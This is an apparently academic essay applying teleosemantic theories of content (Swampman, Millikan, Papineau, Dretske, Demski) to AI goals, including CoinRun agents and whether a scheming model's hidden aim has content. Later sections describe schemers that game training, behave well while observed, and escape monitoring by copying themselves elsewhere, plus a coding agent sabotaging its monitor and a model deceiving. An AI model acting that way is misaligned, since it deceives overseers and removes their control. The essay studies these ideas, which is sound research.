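Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which requires only that some of Swampman's states, such as a belief that it is raining, be true or false in the ordinary way. Almost everyone agrees that he cannot remember Davidson's childhood, and that he would be wrong to think that Davidson's house is his. But many philosophers find it hard to deny that he could have even a simple belief about the rain. Dan Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, reports an informal survey in which the Swampman problem did more than any other to keep his naturalistic colleagues from adopting teleosemantics.

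The two CoinRun networks raise a slightly different problem. Teleosemantics allows both to have goals, but it implies that their goals differ even though the networks are internally identical.

### Whether the intuition is reliable

One reply is that we mistakenly attribute functions to things because they look designed. In nature, nothing as intricate as a rabbit's eye arises without selection, so we are used to inferring a function from a complicated structure. Dretske tried to weaken this habit with a story about his old car, a Tercel. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of the car, identical except that the needle on its "gas gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske argues that our temptation to call the gauge broken has no basis, because nobody and nothing designed the needle to show the fuel level.

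This is persuasive about gauges, but consciousness makes minds a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think a person's conscious experience depends only on their present physical state. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious. The objection is much weaker for the CoinRun networks, since few people would start out convinced that they are conscious.

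Millikan and Neander reply that intuition cannot settle what content is. Water is H2O, and a liquid with a different composition would not be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Similarly, thoughts may turn out to be states with a certain kind of history. If so, Swampman has only states that resemble thoughts.

The comparison with water has an obvious weakness, because water's composition explains how water behaves now, whereas Swampman behaves like Davidson without sharing his history. Millikan's answer depends on her account of "real kinds", which are groups whose members we can reliably generalise about for a good reason. The essence of a real kind is whatever makes its members alike. For gold, this is an inner structure. Frogs are alike mainly because their genes are copies of earlier genes and because selection keeps removing harmful variants, so a student can learn about frogs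 in general by dissecting one.

Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind because they have the same inner structure, so we could infer from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But Millikan argues that no real kind includes both Swampman and the rest of us. Swamp people have nothing in common except that each one duplicates some human, and a continuous series of possible swamp objects connects them to swamp elephants and swamp computers. We can predict that Swampman salivates, but only because he duplicates Davidson and Davidson is human.

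Millikan's test seems to count against her theory when applied to the networks. Whatever we learn about one of the matching CoinRun networks will be true of the other, including what it does when somebody moves the coin. Agents that were all rewarded for touching coins behave much less alike, because some look for coins and others run to the end. Inner structure is a better guide than the rewarded outcome for generalising about what networks will pursue.

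### Real cases and short histories

Papineau argues that imaginary creatures are irrelevant to a theory about the real nature of thought, just as imaginary liquids are irrelevant to chemistry. He concedes that real counterexamples would threaten the theory if there were enough of them. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many. For example, a chance mutation might give a creature a new inner state R that responds to snakes and makes her avoid them. Her offspring inherit R and avoid snakes in the same way. R has a history of selection only in the offspring, so teleosemantics implies that only they represent snakes. Every innate type of representation must have had a first bearer like this creature.

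A teleosemanticist can accept this result more easily than the one about Swampman, because the first bearer lacks only one kind of content. Peters cites a further worry from Graham Macdonald that if R represented nothing in the first creature, selection cannot have favoured R for representing anything. This worry does not seem serious, because selection favoured R for responding to snakes and causing a useful movement, and according to teleosemantics a state becomes a representation by being favoured for such things. Still, Peters's argument and the CoinRun pair make it harder to dismiss duplicates as fiction. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, defends even outlandish cases, arguing that they illustrate how scientists reason.

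Shea's theory makes the missing history easier to acquire. He agrees that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it as Swampman acts, gets feedback and settles into patterns that succeed. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend this view for language models because it does not require biological evolution. It is less clear how the view would apply to a network that arose by chance and whose parameters never change. Such a network cannot learn through updates, but people might keep running it because it works, and the network could then count as contributing to its own persistence.

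### Demski's version

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, removes the biology from teleosemantics. In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about the land and not the other way round. The information that each carries about the other is equal:

I(map; land) = I(land; map)

But the mapmaker changes the map to fit the land and leaves the land as it is.

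A reader named James Diacoumis objected that nothing had optimised Swampman's thoughts. In reply, *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming they serve a purpose, whatever their origin. At first, Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

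Demski thinks both senses have problems. In a large enough universe, drifting atoms of gas will at some moment spell "1+1=2". In the structural sense, this pattern counts as a true statement, because assuming a purpose predicts this patch of gas very well at that moment, even though it predicts gases badly in general. The historical sense avoids this problem, but then Swampman's thoughts seem to mean nothing. Demski suggests they might soon gain meaning anyway, because Swampman's own brain starts correcting them as he looks around.

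Diacoumis has a better way to exclude the gas. Nothing in the gas is set up to produce or use the pattern, whereas Swampman has a complete system of producers and consumers. So a non-historical theory can keep this part of Millikan's account without her requirement of past selection. Diacoumis admits that it may then be unclear which consumer determines the content.

Demski's formula applies more easily to beliefs than to goals, because a goal is not supposed to reflect how things are. The natural counterpart for goals is that a goal is about the outcome that a system's actions are optimised to bring about. The two CoinRun networks then have different goals in the historical sense. In the structural sense they have the same goal, probably to reach the end of the level, since that goal predicts what both networks do when the coin is somewhere else.

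### Copied, imitated, merged and edited networks

Software makes it easy to separate a network's structure from its history. The table compares three kinds of theory. A strict historical theory requires selection in the system's own past, an inheritance theory also lets functions pass to copies, and a non-historical theory is based only on how the system works now. The verdicts in the table are inferences from these rules and from the assumption that the original networks have goal states.

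| Case | Strict historical theory | Inheritance theory | Non-historical theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters, different rewarded outcomes | Different goals | Different goals | Same goal |
| Copy on another machine | No goal | Original's goal | Original's goal |
| Network trained to imitate an agent | At most a goal of matching the agent's moves | Agent's goal only if imitation copies the inner state | Agent's goal if the inner workings are alike |
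| Average of two models | No goal | Whatever the surviving parts inherit | Depends on how the new network works |
| Goal state edited by hand | Old goal, badly pursued | Old goal, badly pursued | New goal |
| Chance match | No goal | No goal | Same goal |

Users of a commercial model normally interact with copies of it. The strict theory implies that a model loses its goals whenever somebody moves the file, which is absurd. Millikan's theory avoids this result. According to Mohan Matthen's *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, her central insight was to base functions on copying or reproduction. So a newborn's heart is for pumping blood even though selection has not yet acted on that heart. A copied file also passes Kingsbury's test for copying, because the original causes the copy and a change in the original would have changed the copy. Swampman fails the test because he resembles Davidson only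 by coincidence.

Butlin does not count a network trained to copy an agent's moves as an agent. The original agent makes its moves because of what they lead to, but this explains the copy's moves only indirectly, by explaining where the training data came from. Butlin also considers basing agency on reasoning in the moment instead of on history. He objects that neither DQN nor AlexNet does much of this reasoning, which would make it hard to explain why only DQN is an agent.

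By Kingsbury's test, the mimic's behaviour seems to be a copy of the agent's, but its inner states need not be copies, because the training data specified only the moves. A mimic might therefore inherit a tendency to head for coins without inheriting a goal state. Developers face a similar question when they train a small model on a large model's answers.

Merging two networks that work can produce one that doesn't. Take the network with two parameters, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. Suppose training has produced one version with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and another with a = 0.5 and b = 2. Both turn an input of 1 into the correct output, 1. Averaging them gives a = b = 1.25, so the output becomes 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56. An inheritance theorist could say that the merged network malfunctions, because its parts descend from parts that gave the right output. But a child gets each gene whole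 from one parent, and 1.25 is not a copy of either 2 or 0.5. The case for inheritance is stronger if both models came from the same earlier model and still share most of their circuits, since averaging leaves the shared parts unchanged.

Direct editing creates a different difficulty for historical theories. Suppose a researcher changes a few parameters by hand, and an agent that used to collect coins now collects gems. Selection never favoured the altered state for getting gems, so these theories imply that the agent still wants coins and has become bad at getting them. This is hard to believe if the agent now plans skilfully to get gems and ignores coins. It would also mean that a developer who edits a model to replace a harmful goal may leave the goal in place and only disrupt its pursuit. Shea could say that the state has a new function by design, but then its content depends on the researcher's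 intentions. The historical theorist has a better reply if the researcher tries many edits and keeps the one that works, because this is a short process of selection.

Chance matches are realistic only for tiny networks. If each parameter has 16 bits, two random parameters match a given pair about once in 4.3 billion tries, which a computer could manage. Ten parameters match about once in 10⁴⁸ tries. If somebody generates random networks and keeps the first one that works, the search is a selection process. Demski and several commenters make a similar point about Swampman, that almost all people formed by chance would talk nonsense and the philosopher who tells the story has chosen one who does not.

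### Causal powers

Jerry Fodor and others have argued that science should classify mental states by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about, and not by their history, because science explains events by their causes. On this view, science should treat Davidson's kidney and Swampman's alike because they have the same causal powers, and it should treat their beliefs alike for the same reason.

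The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this rule would disrupt biology. If a kidney is whatever has a healthy kidney's powers, Swampman has kidneys and some people on dialysis do not. Biologists also use plainly historical categories, such as offspring and species. Millikan adds, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), that psychology would gain little generality from defining its states by their functional roles. Different mechanisms could play the same role, so no single science would cover human, Martian and robot psychology.

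These replies show that historical categories are legitimate, but not that content is one of them. Rosa Cao observes that history-based theories fit uneasily with cognitive science and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. The same is true of research on networks. The experiment that altered the Othello model's activations, for example, would have had the same result on a duplicate with a different history. Predicting what a network will do requires knowing its causal powers, not its past. History is more useful for identifying a network's errors, because an error requires a standard that the network's present behaviour can fail to meet.

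### Functions without history

Some philosophers have tried to base this standard on how a system works now. In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. The account applies equally well to Swampman and to Boorse's rabbits. It also suits the study of networks, since researchers can find out what a circuit contributes by removing it.

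Malfunction is hard to explain without history, because a heart that cannot pump contributes nothing to circulation and so seems to have no function. We could say it is supposed to pump because other hearts do, but then we have to explain what makes it a heart. If it is a heart because it descends from other hearts, the explanation relies on history again. If it is a heart because of its structure, a sufficiently deformed heart will not count as one. Millikan concludes that Swampman's organs work properly or improperly only relative to somebody's interests. She says that if his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking.

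Michael Tye suggested in 1998 that Swampman's states represent whatever they track while he is functioning well in his surroundings. Peters objects that content would then change for odd reasons. For example, a creature might waste energy by always fleeing from a harmless animal. If these animals later catch a disease that is deadly to her, fleeing starts to benefit her, and on Tye's proposal her inner state starts to represent them, although nothing in her has changed. The proposal is even harder to apply to a network, which has no obvious way of flourishing apart from doing what its users want.

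It is also unclear which of a system's dispositions should count in fixing its content. Millikan argues that what Swampman actually does doesn't settle what he is thinking about, since he may never act on some thoughts and may misapply others. But if we count everything he would do in any possible situation, we have to include what he would do at magicians' conventions and in laboratories full of illusions. She sees no principled way to draw the line without appealing to history. CoinRun raises the same problem, because the agent's dispositions in the training levels fit both goals.

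On Cummins's account, a circuit's function depends on which capacity researchers choose to explain, and they can choose this just as they can choose which levels to test. The circuit that drives the agent to the right has the function of getting it to the end if they are explaining its capacity to finish levels, and of getting it to the coin if they are explaining its capacity to collect coins in the training levels. The account gives the two matching networks the same functions, but whether an agent that runs past a coin has failed depends on which capacity they choose.

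## Whether a goal that training did not reward can have content

An agent that runs past a coin at least pursues something that used to lead to its reward. A schemer is supposed to have an aim that its training never rewarded, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to behave well in training because it expects to gain power that way. If teleosemantics is true, it is hard to see how any model could have such an aim:

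1. A goal state is for the effect that explains why training kept it.
2. Training kept the schemer's goal state because it led to good behaviour in training.
3. So the schemer's goal state is for good behaviour in training, and not for paperclips.

This argument combines Papineau's theory of desire with Carlsmith's account of how training could produce a schemer. Papineau was not writing about AI, and Carlsmith does not rely on a theory of content, so neither has defended the conclusion. The argument does not seem to have appeared in print. The closest published argument is an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on Papineau's theory, a desire nobody has had before has no content when it first occurs. The schemer looks like a worse problem for the theory, because the theory would give its goal state a content that makes the model sound harmless.

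The conclusion would also change what the schemer believes. On Papineau's theory, as in the trip to the fridge, what a belief is about depends on what the accompanying desire is for. Suppose a schemer has a state that we would describe as the belief that behaving well now will bring power later, and this state combines with the goal state to produce an honest answer. If the goal is good behaviour in training, the answer achieves it whether or not power follows, so the belief is not about power. Papineau could resist this if the same belief also guided other actions, but a schemer that is still waiting for its chance may not have taken any other actions of that kind.

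Papineau's chocolate criterion gives him reason to doubt that a state is always for the effect that explains its survival. By this criterion, a desire is for whatever its owner pursues regardless of what else it leads to. A schemer pursues good behaviour only as a means, so its desire is for something else, even if good behaviour is why the desire survived training. But anyone who relies on this criterion concedes that training history alone does not fix the goal.

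Whether training kept a schemer's goal state because it led to good behaviour depends on how the goal arose.

### Coins over all time and endless curiosity

A model *games* its training, in Carlsmith's sense, if it understands how the training works and deliberately aims at whatever earns a high score. To do this in order to gain power later, it needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode. Carlsmith describes two ways it could get one.

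The aim may form for unrelated reasons before the gaming starts. Suppose developers reward a model for getting gold coins in each episode, and the model acquires the goal of getting gold coins over all time. Until it learns there are other episodes, this goal produces much the same behaviour as a goal limited to the present episode. Later it learns about its situation, works out that surviving training and escaping control will get it the most coins in the long run, and starts to game its training.

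Training kept this model's goal state because it led to coins, at least until the gaming began. The selection theory therefore implies that the model's goal is to get coins, which preserves much of the hidden aim. But the theory excludes "over all time", the part that makes the model dangerous, because only coins within the episode earned any reward. The unlimited time horizon merely accompanied that success, as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping.

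Developers can select against a long time horizon if they act before the model begins to game its training. Carlsmith suggests offering the model the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and training it to refuse. Suppose that 2% of episodes offer such a trade, and that a policy of seeking coins over all time accepts each one and loses 1 point. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of that policy fall by 0.02 per unit of time. If its probability starts at 50%, it will be about 12% after 100 units. If the model then begins to game its training, it will refuse every trade it meets there, so the long-horizon policy will earn the same reward as a short-horizon one and its probability will stay at 12%.

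Once the gaming starts, training keeps the goal state because it leads to good behaviour. If only recent selection counts, as on the modern history view, the state's content will eventually change from getting coins to behaving well, even if the state stays the same. The model would then lose its aim by hiding it. This seems a good reason not to combine Papineau's formula with the modern history view, at least for goals.

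Alternatively, training may produce the long-term aim *because* it leads to gaming. Carlsmith imagines a model that is supposed to help people with science but has developed an urge to satisfy its own curiosity within the episode. The urge sometimes lowers its reward, so training will tend to change it. Training could replace the urge with the rewarded goal, or it could extend the curiosity far into the future. A model that wants to understand the universe in the long run has a reason to score well now, so the second change would also raise its reward.

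The argument is strongest for this curious model. Its long-term aim survived because it led the model to game its training, and an aim of making paperclips would have had the same effect. Carlsmith notes that even a wish for the developers to get raises could make a model game its training, if high scores led to raises. He would not call that model a schemer, because it isn't seeking power for AIs. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* long-term curiosity but selection *for* gaming.

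However, some aims may cause gaming more reliably than others. Carlsmith mentions very resource-hungry ones, such as maximising something over all of space and time. If so, the reach of the curious model's aim helps to explain why training kept it, although its object does not. For the coin model, only the object helps to explain this. If we included every such explanatory property in a goal's content, as Agar does for the frog, the coin model would want coins but have no long-term ambition. The curious model would want an enormous amount of something, but there would be no fact about what it wanted unless its earlier curiosity supplied one.

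Gradient descent may not be able to produce the curious model, because it makes only small changes that each improve the score. Slightly extending the model's time horizon might not lead to any gaming. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and doubts that any tiny change to his synapses would make him care most about the distant future. But he does not rule it out, since people have wrongly concluded that eyes could not evolve by small steps. He also describes a mixed case, in which a long-term drive arises by chance among many others and causes a little gaming, and training then strengthens it. The function of that drive would depend on how much of its history counts toward fixing it.

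Once a model consistently games its training, its particular aim no longer affects how it behaves there, so the aim might drift from paperclips to something else, a possibility Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. On the selection theory, this drift would not change the content of the goal state. But it could completely change what the model does after training.

### Ways to keep the hidden aim

The most promising reply is to explain the goal's content as a combination of concepts. A language model has presumably acquired a concept of paperclips from text. If its goal state combines this concept with others, such as *make* and *as many as possible*, the state can be about making paperclips even if training never rewarded making them. On this view, training would still supply the content of each concept, and it would have kept the planning circuits because they steer the model towards whatever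 the goal state describes.

This reply requires the model to have a goal state with parts, and a messy model might have only a collection of heuristics, none of which stands for paperclips. The reply also gives up Papineau's formula for the goal as a whole, since the model's present structure determines which concepts the goal state contains. However, researchers could test the reply by altering the representation of paperclips that a model uses to answer questions and seeing whether its plans change as well.

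Derived functions are less helpful. A new pattern on a chameleon's skin gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, and a new goal might likewise get its content from the mechanism that formed it. But if training kept this mechanism because it produced goals that led to good behaviour, the hidden aim would also have the function of leading to good behaviour. If training kept it because it adopted goals from instructions, a model that ended up wanting paperclips would be like a chameleon that turned the wrong colour. The chameleon's pattern still has the derived function of matching the background, and the model's goal would still have the function of promoting whatever the instructions asked for.

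The reply would work only if the mechanism produced the hidden aim by operating correctly. Carlsmith describes a possible case in which a model with a jumble of impulses towards coins reflects on them and decides that it really wants coins over all time. If training had favoured this kind of reflection because it made goals more coherent, the resulting goal could have a derived function with the same long-term scope, but that assumes a lot about what training selected for.

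Neander's theory bases a state's content on what the system was selected to respond to. If the coin model's goal state responds to coins, an extended version of her theory could allow that state to be about coins even after the gaming starts. The extended theory could not do the same for an aim of filling the future with paperclips, because future paperclips cannot have caused anything. A schemer's mechanisms do respond to signs of what its evaluators will reward, so the theory might explain how the schemer represents its evaluators, but not what it wants.

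Another option is to drop the requirement of past selection. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski recalls being willing to ascribe meaning to Swampman's thoughts because we can still make good sense of them as optimised to match the world. Similarly, a schemer's goal state could be about paperclips because we can best understand its plans as optimised for making them. But then the goal's content comes from how the model works now, and training no longer fixes it.

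Interpretationists can similarly attribute the hidden aim because it makes the best sense of what the model does, or would do if it had the chance. John, a speaker in the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, proposes a more exact standard. Something is well modelled as optimised for an objective if the shortest program that generates it is, in effect, "find what maximises this objective under these constraints". In training, "maximise reward" probably describes a schemer's behaviour more briefly than "maximise paperclips, given that high scores lead to power". If we include what the model does after escaping, the reward description needs a long list of exceptions, and the paperclip description becomes the shorter of the two.

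The drawback is that the verdict depends on which behaviour we include. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic tests for goals, and asks how we can distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it. A schemer that never gets an opportunity is a hard case of this kind, because an interpretationist who says it wanted paperclips has to rely on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

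### Aligned by definition

Even if the original argument implies that a trained model always has the goal its developers trained it for, this should not reassure anybody. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the idea of a trained model that is itself an optimizer, distinguishes a system's "purpose", the task that training shaped it to perform, from its "goal", whatever the system itself optimizes for. According to the paper, every AI system has a purpose, but it may not have a goal. The argument shows at most that good behaviour is the schemer's purpose in this sense, and calling that purpose a "goal" leaves open what the model is optimizing for.

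Suppose that a model behaves well until its monitoring fails, then copies itself to another company's servers and starts acquiring factories to make paperclips. If its goal was good behaviour, its goal state has malfunctioned. But the malfunction is unusually well organised. Unlike a failing heart, the model waits until it is unobserved, works around obstacles and behaves normally again when somebody looks. To predict what it will do next, we need to know that its plans converge on paperclips, so we will need another word for this if we may not call it the model's goal.

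The theory may not even imply that the model has malfunctioned. The goal state's past successes all occurred in training, so its content could be *good behaviour* or *good behaviour in training*. If its content is *good behaviour in training*, the model's escape doesn't conflict with its goal. Selection history does not settle which content it has, just as it does not settle whether the frog's state R covers specks that move too fast for any frog to catch.

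Whether the model counts as aligned also depends on how we define misalignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions, including one by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. On this definition, a schemer whose only goal was good behaviour would presumably be aligned.

Relabelling the goal makes less difference under the definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where an AI system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are those present in the system or its training. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral, but had no information about the funeral, the joke is a mistake, not misalignment. If the paperclip model's escape causes harm, it is misaligned under this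 definition whatever the right theory of content is, because the reason for the escape lies in the model.

"The goal its developers trained it for" can only mean the rewarded outcome, which may not be what the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. If those systems had the goal that training selected for, that goal may have been to persuade their judges.

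### Whether past selection explains present behaviour

Teleosemanticists could reply that content is meant to set a standard of success, not to predict behaviour, and that something else explains what the system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one candidate, narrow content, which is whatever comes closest to ordinary content while depending only on a creature's present internal state. Davidson and Swampman have the same narrow content by definition, and so do the two matching CoinRun networks. A schemer's goal state could then have good behaviour as its ordinary content and paperclips as its narrow content.

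Butlin similarly limits what his theory of goals is meant to explain. He offers it to distinguish the norms that apply to agents from those that apply to other things, such as hearts, and not to explain how goal-directed behaviour differs from habit in animals.

This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that content fixed by training explains what a model does. Some teleosemanticists also cannot use it. Price defended Millikan's interpretation of the kimu by arguing that it made better sense of their behaviour, so she could hardly say that content need not make sense of a scheming model's behaviour. The standard of success alone is not much use here, because developers already know that they don't want their model to escape.

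Dretske tried to show how history could explain present behaviour. He distinguished a behaviour's triggering cause, which makes it happen now, from its structuring cause, which explains why that trigger leads to that behaviour. When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is someone pressing the button, and the structuring cause is the electrician's earlier work, which explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light.

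Butlin describes a bird that has learned to eat red pellets. A visual state triggers each peck, and learning connected that state to pecking partly because the state was correlated with red pellets. For Dretske, this correlation underlies the state's content, so the content helps explain why the bird is disposed to peck.

Training is a structuring cause of a network's dispositions. It can explain why a schemer gives honest answers during training, because honest answers earned reward. But a sign that nobody is watching would trigger the schemer's escape, and no earlier escape helped to connect that sign with escaping. Training did produce the goal state, the planning ability and the picture of the world that together lead the model to escape, but the goal state's history of producing good behaviour does not explain why these three now lead to an escape.

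Dretske's approach works better for the coin model. The coins it encountered in training explain why its planning is directed at coins, but not why it plans beyond the episode. So content based on selection can explain a model's behaviour when that behaviour continues what training rewarded, but it explains much less when the model does something new and harmful.

### How investigators identify motives

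In practice, people who investigate a model's misbehaviour do not define its motive by what training rewarded. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine that a company's coding agent has put a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or just confused. Calling both cases malfunctions would hide this difference, which matters most because the two cases would need very different fixes.

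*Why Did My Model Do That?* found that the most effective way to test a hypothesis about a motive was to change something in the situation and see what happened, although it can be hard to tell what else the change affected. In one case, the paper concluded that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, had deceived because it wanted to be consistent with what it had apparently done earlier. Since the true motive is often unknown, the paper recommends combining several methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

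METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident, similarly inferred the motives of OpenAI's agents from their messages and written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. These are separate questions only if a motive is something other than what training selected for.

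Training history is still useful evidence about motives, since a model rewarded for coins is more likely to want coins than stamps. Researchers can also test motives with new rewards. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likes the idea of rewarding a model for arbitrary or misaligned behaviour to see whether it acts as a reward-seeker would. A model that valued good behaviour for its own sake might resist. A schemer would probably comply as long as it believed it was still in training, so the test could not distinguish a schemer from a reward-seeker.

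### What realists and reductionists gain

Belrose and Pope argued against goal realism, the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. A selection theory partly supports goal realism. It implies that there are facts about what a goal state is for, and that behaviour alone does not determine them, since the two matching CoinRun networks behave identically but have different goals. But a realist who worries about scheming needs a hidden aim that explains what the model does, and under Papineau's formula the curious model cannot have one.

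The formula gives no reason to think scheming less likely, although it also seems to undermine the counting argument, which assumes that a huge variety of goals would lead to scheming. If every schemer's goal state is for good behaviour in training, then a schemer that would make paperclips and one that would make staples have the same goal, so there is no variety to count. But training adjusts parameters, and the number of parameter settings that would make a model turn against its developers does not depend on how philosophers classify its goals.

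Goal reductionists, who hold that talk of goals is only a way of classifying behaviour, can describe the schemer more naturally than someone using Papineau's formula can. If a model escapes and devotes itself to making paperclips, "it wants paperclips" is a good summary of its behaviour, and that is all a reductionist needs to say it has that goal. Reductionists have more trouble with a schemer that has not yet acted, because they have to find the hidden aim in what the model would do in other situations.

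The realist's position is stronger if the hidden aim is built from concepts, because there is then a fact about what the model's goal is before it acts, and this fact can help explain what it does later. Selection would determine what the concepts are about, but the model's present structure would determine which of them make up its goal. This kind of realism requires an identifiable state that combines concepts and guides planning across many situations, though the state need not be a separate component that stores the goal. A theory of content cannot settle whether models have such a state, but experiments on their inner workings could help.
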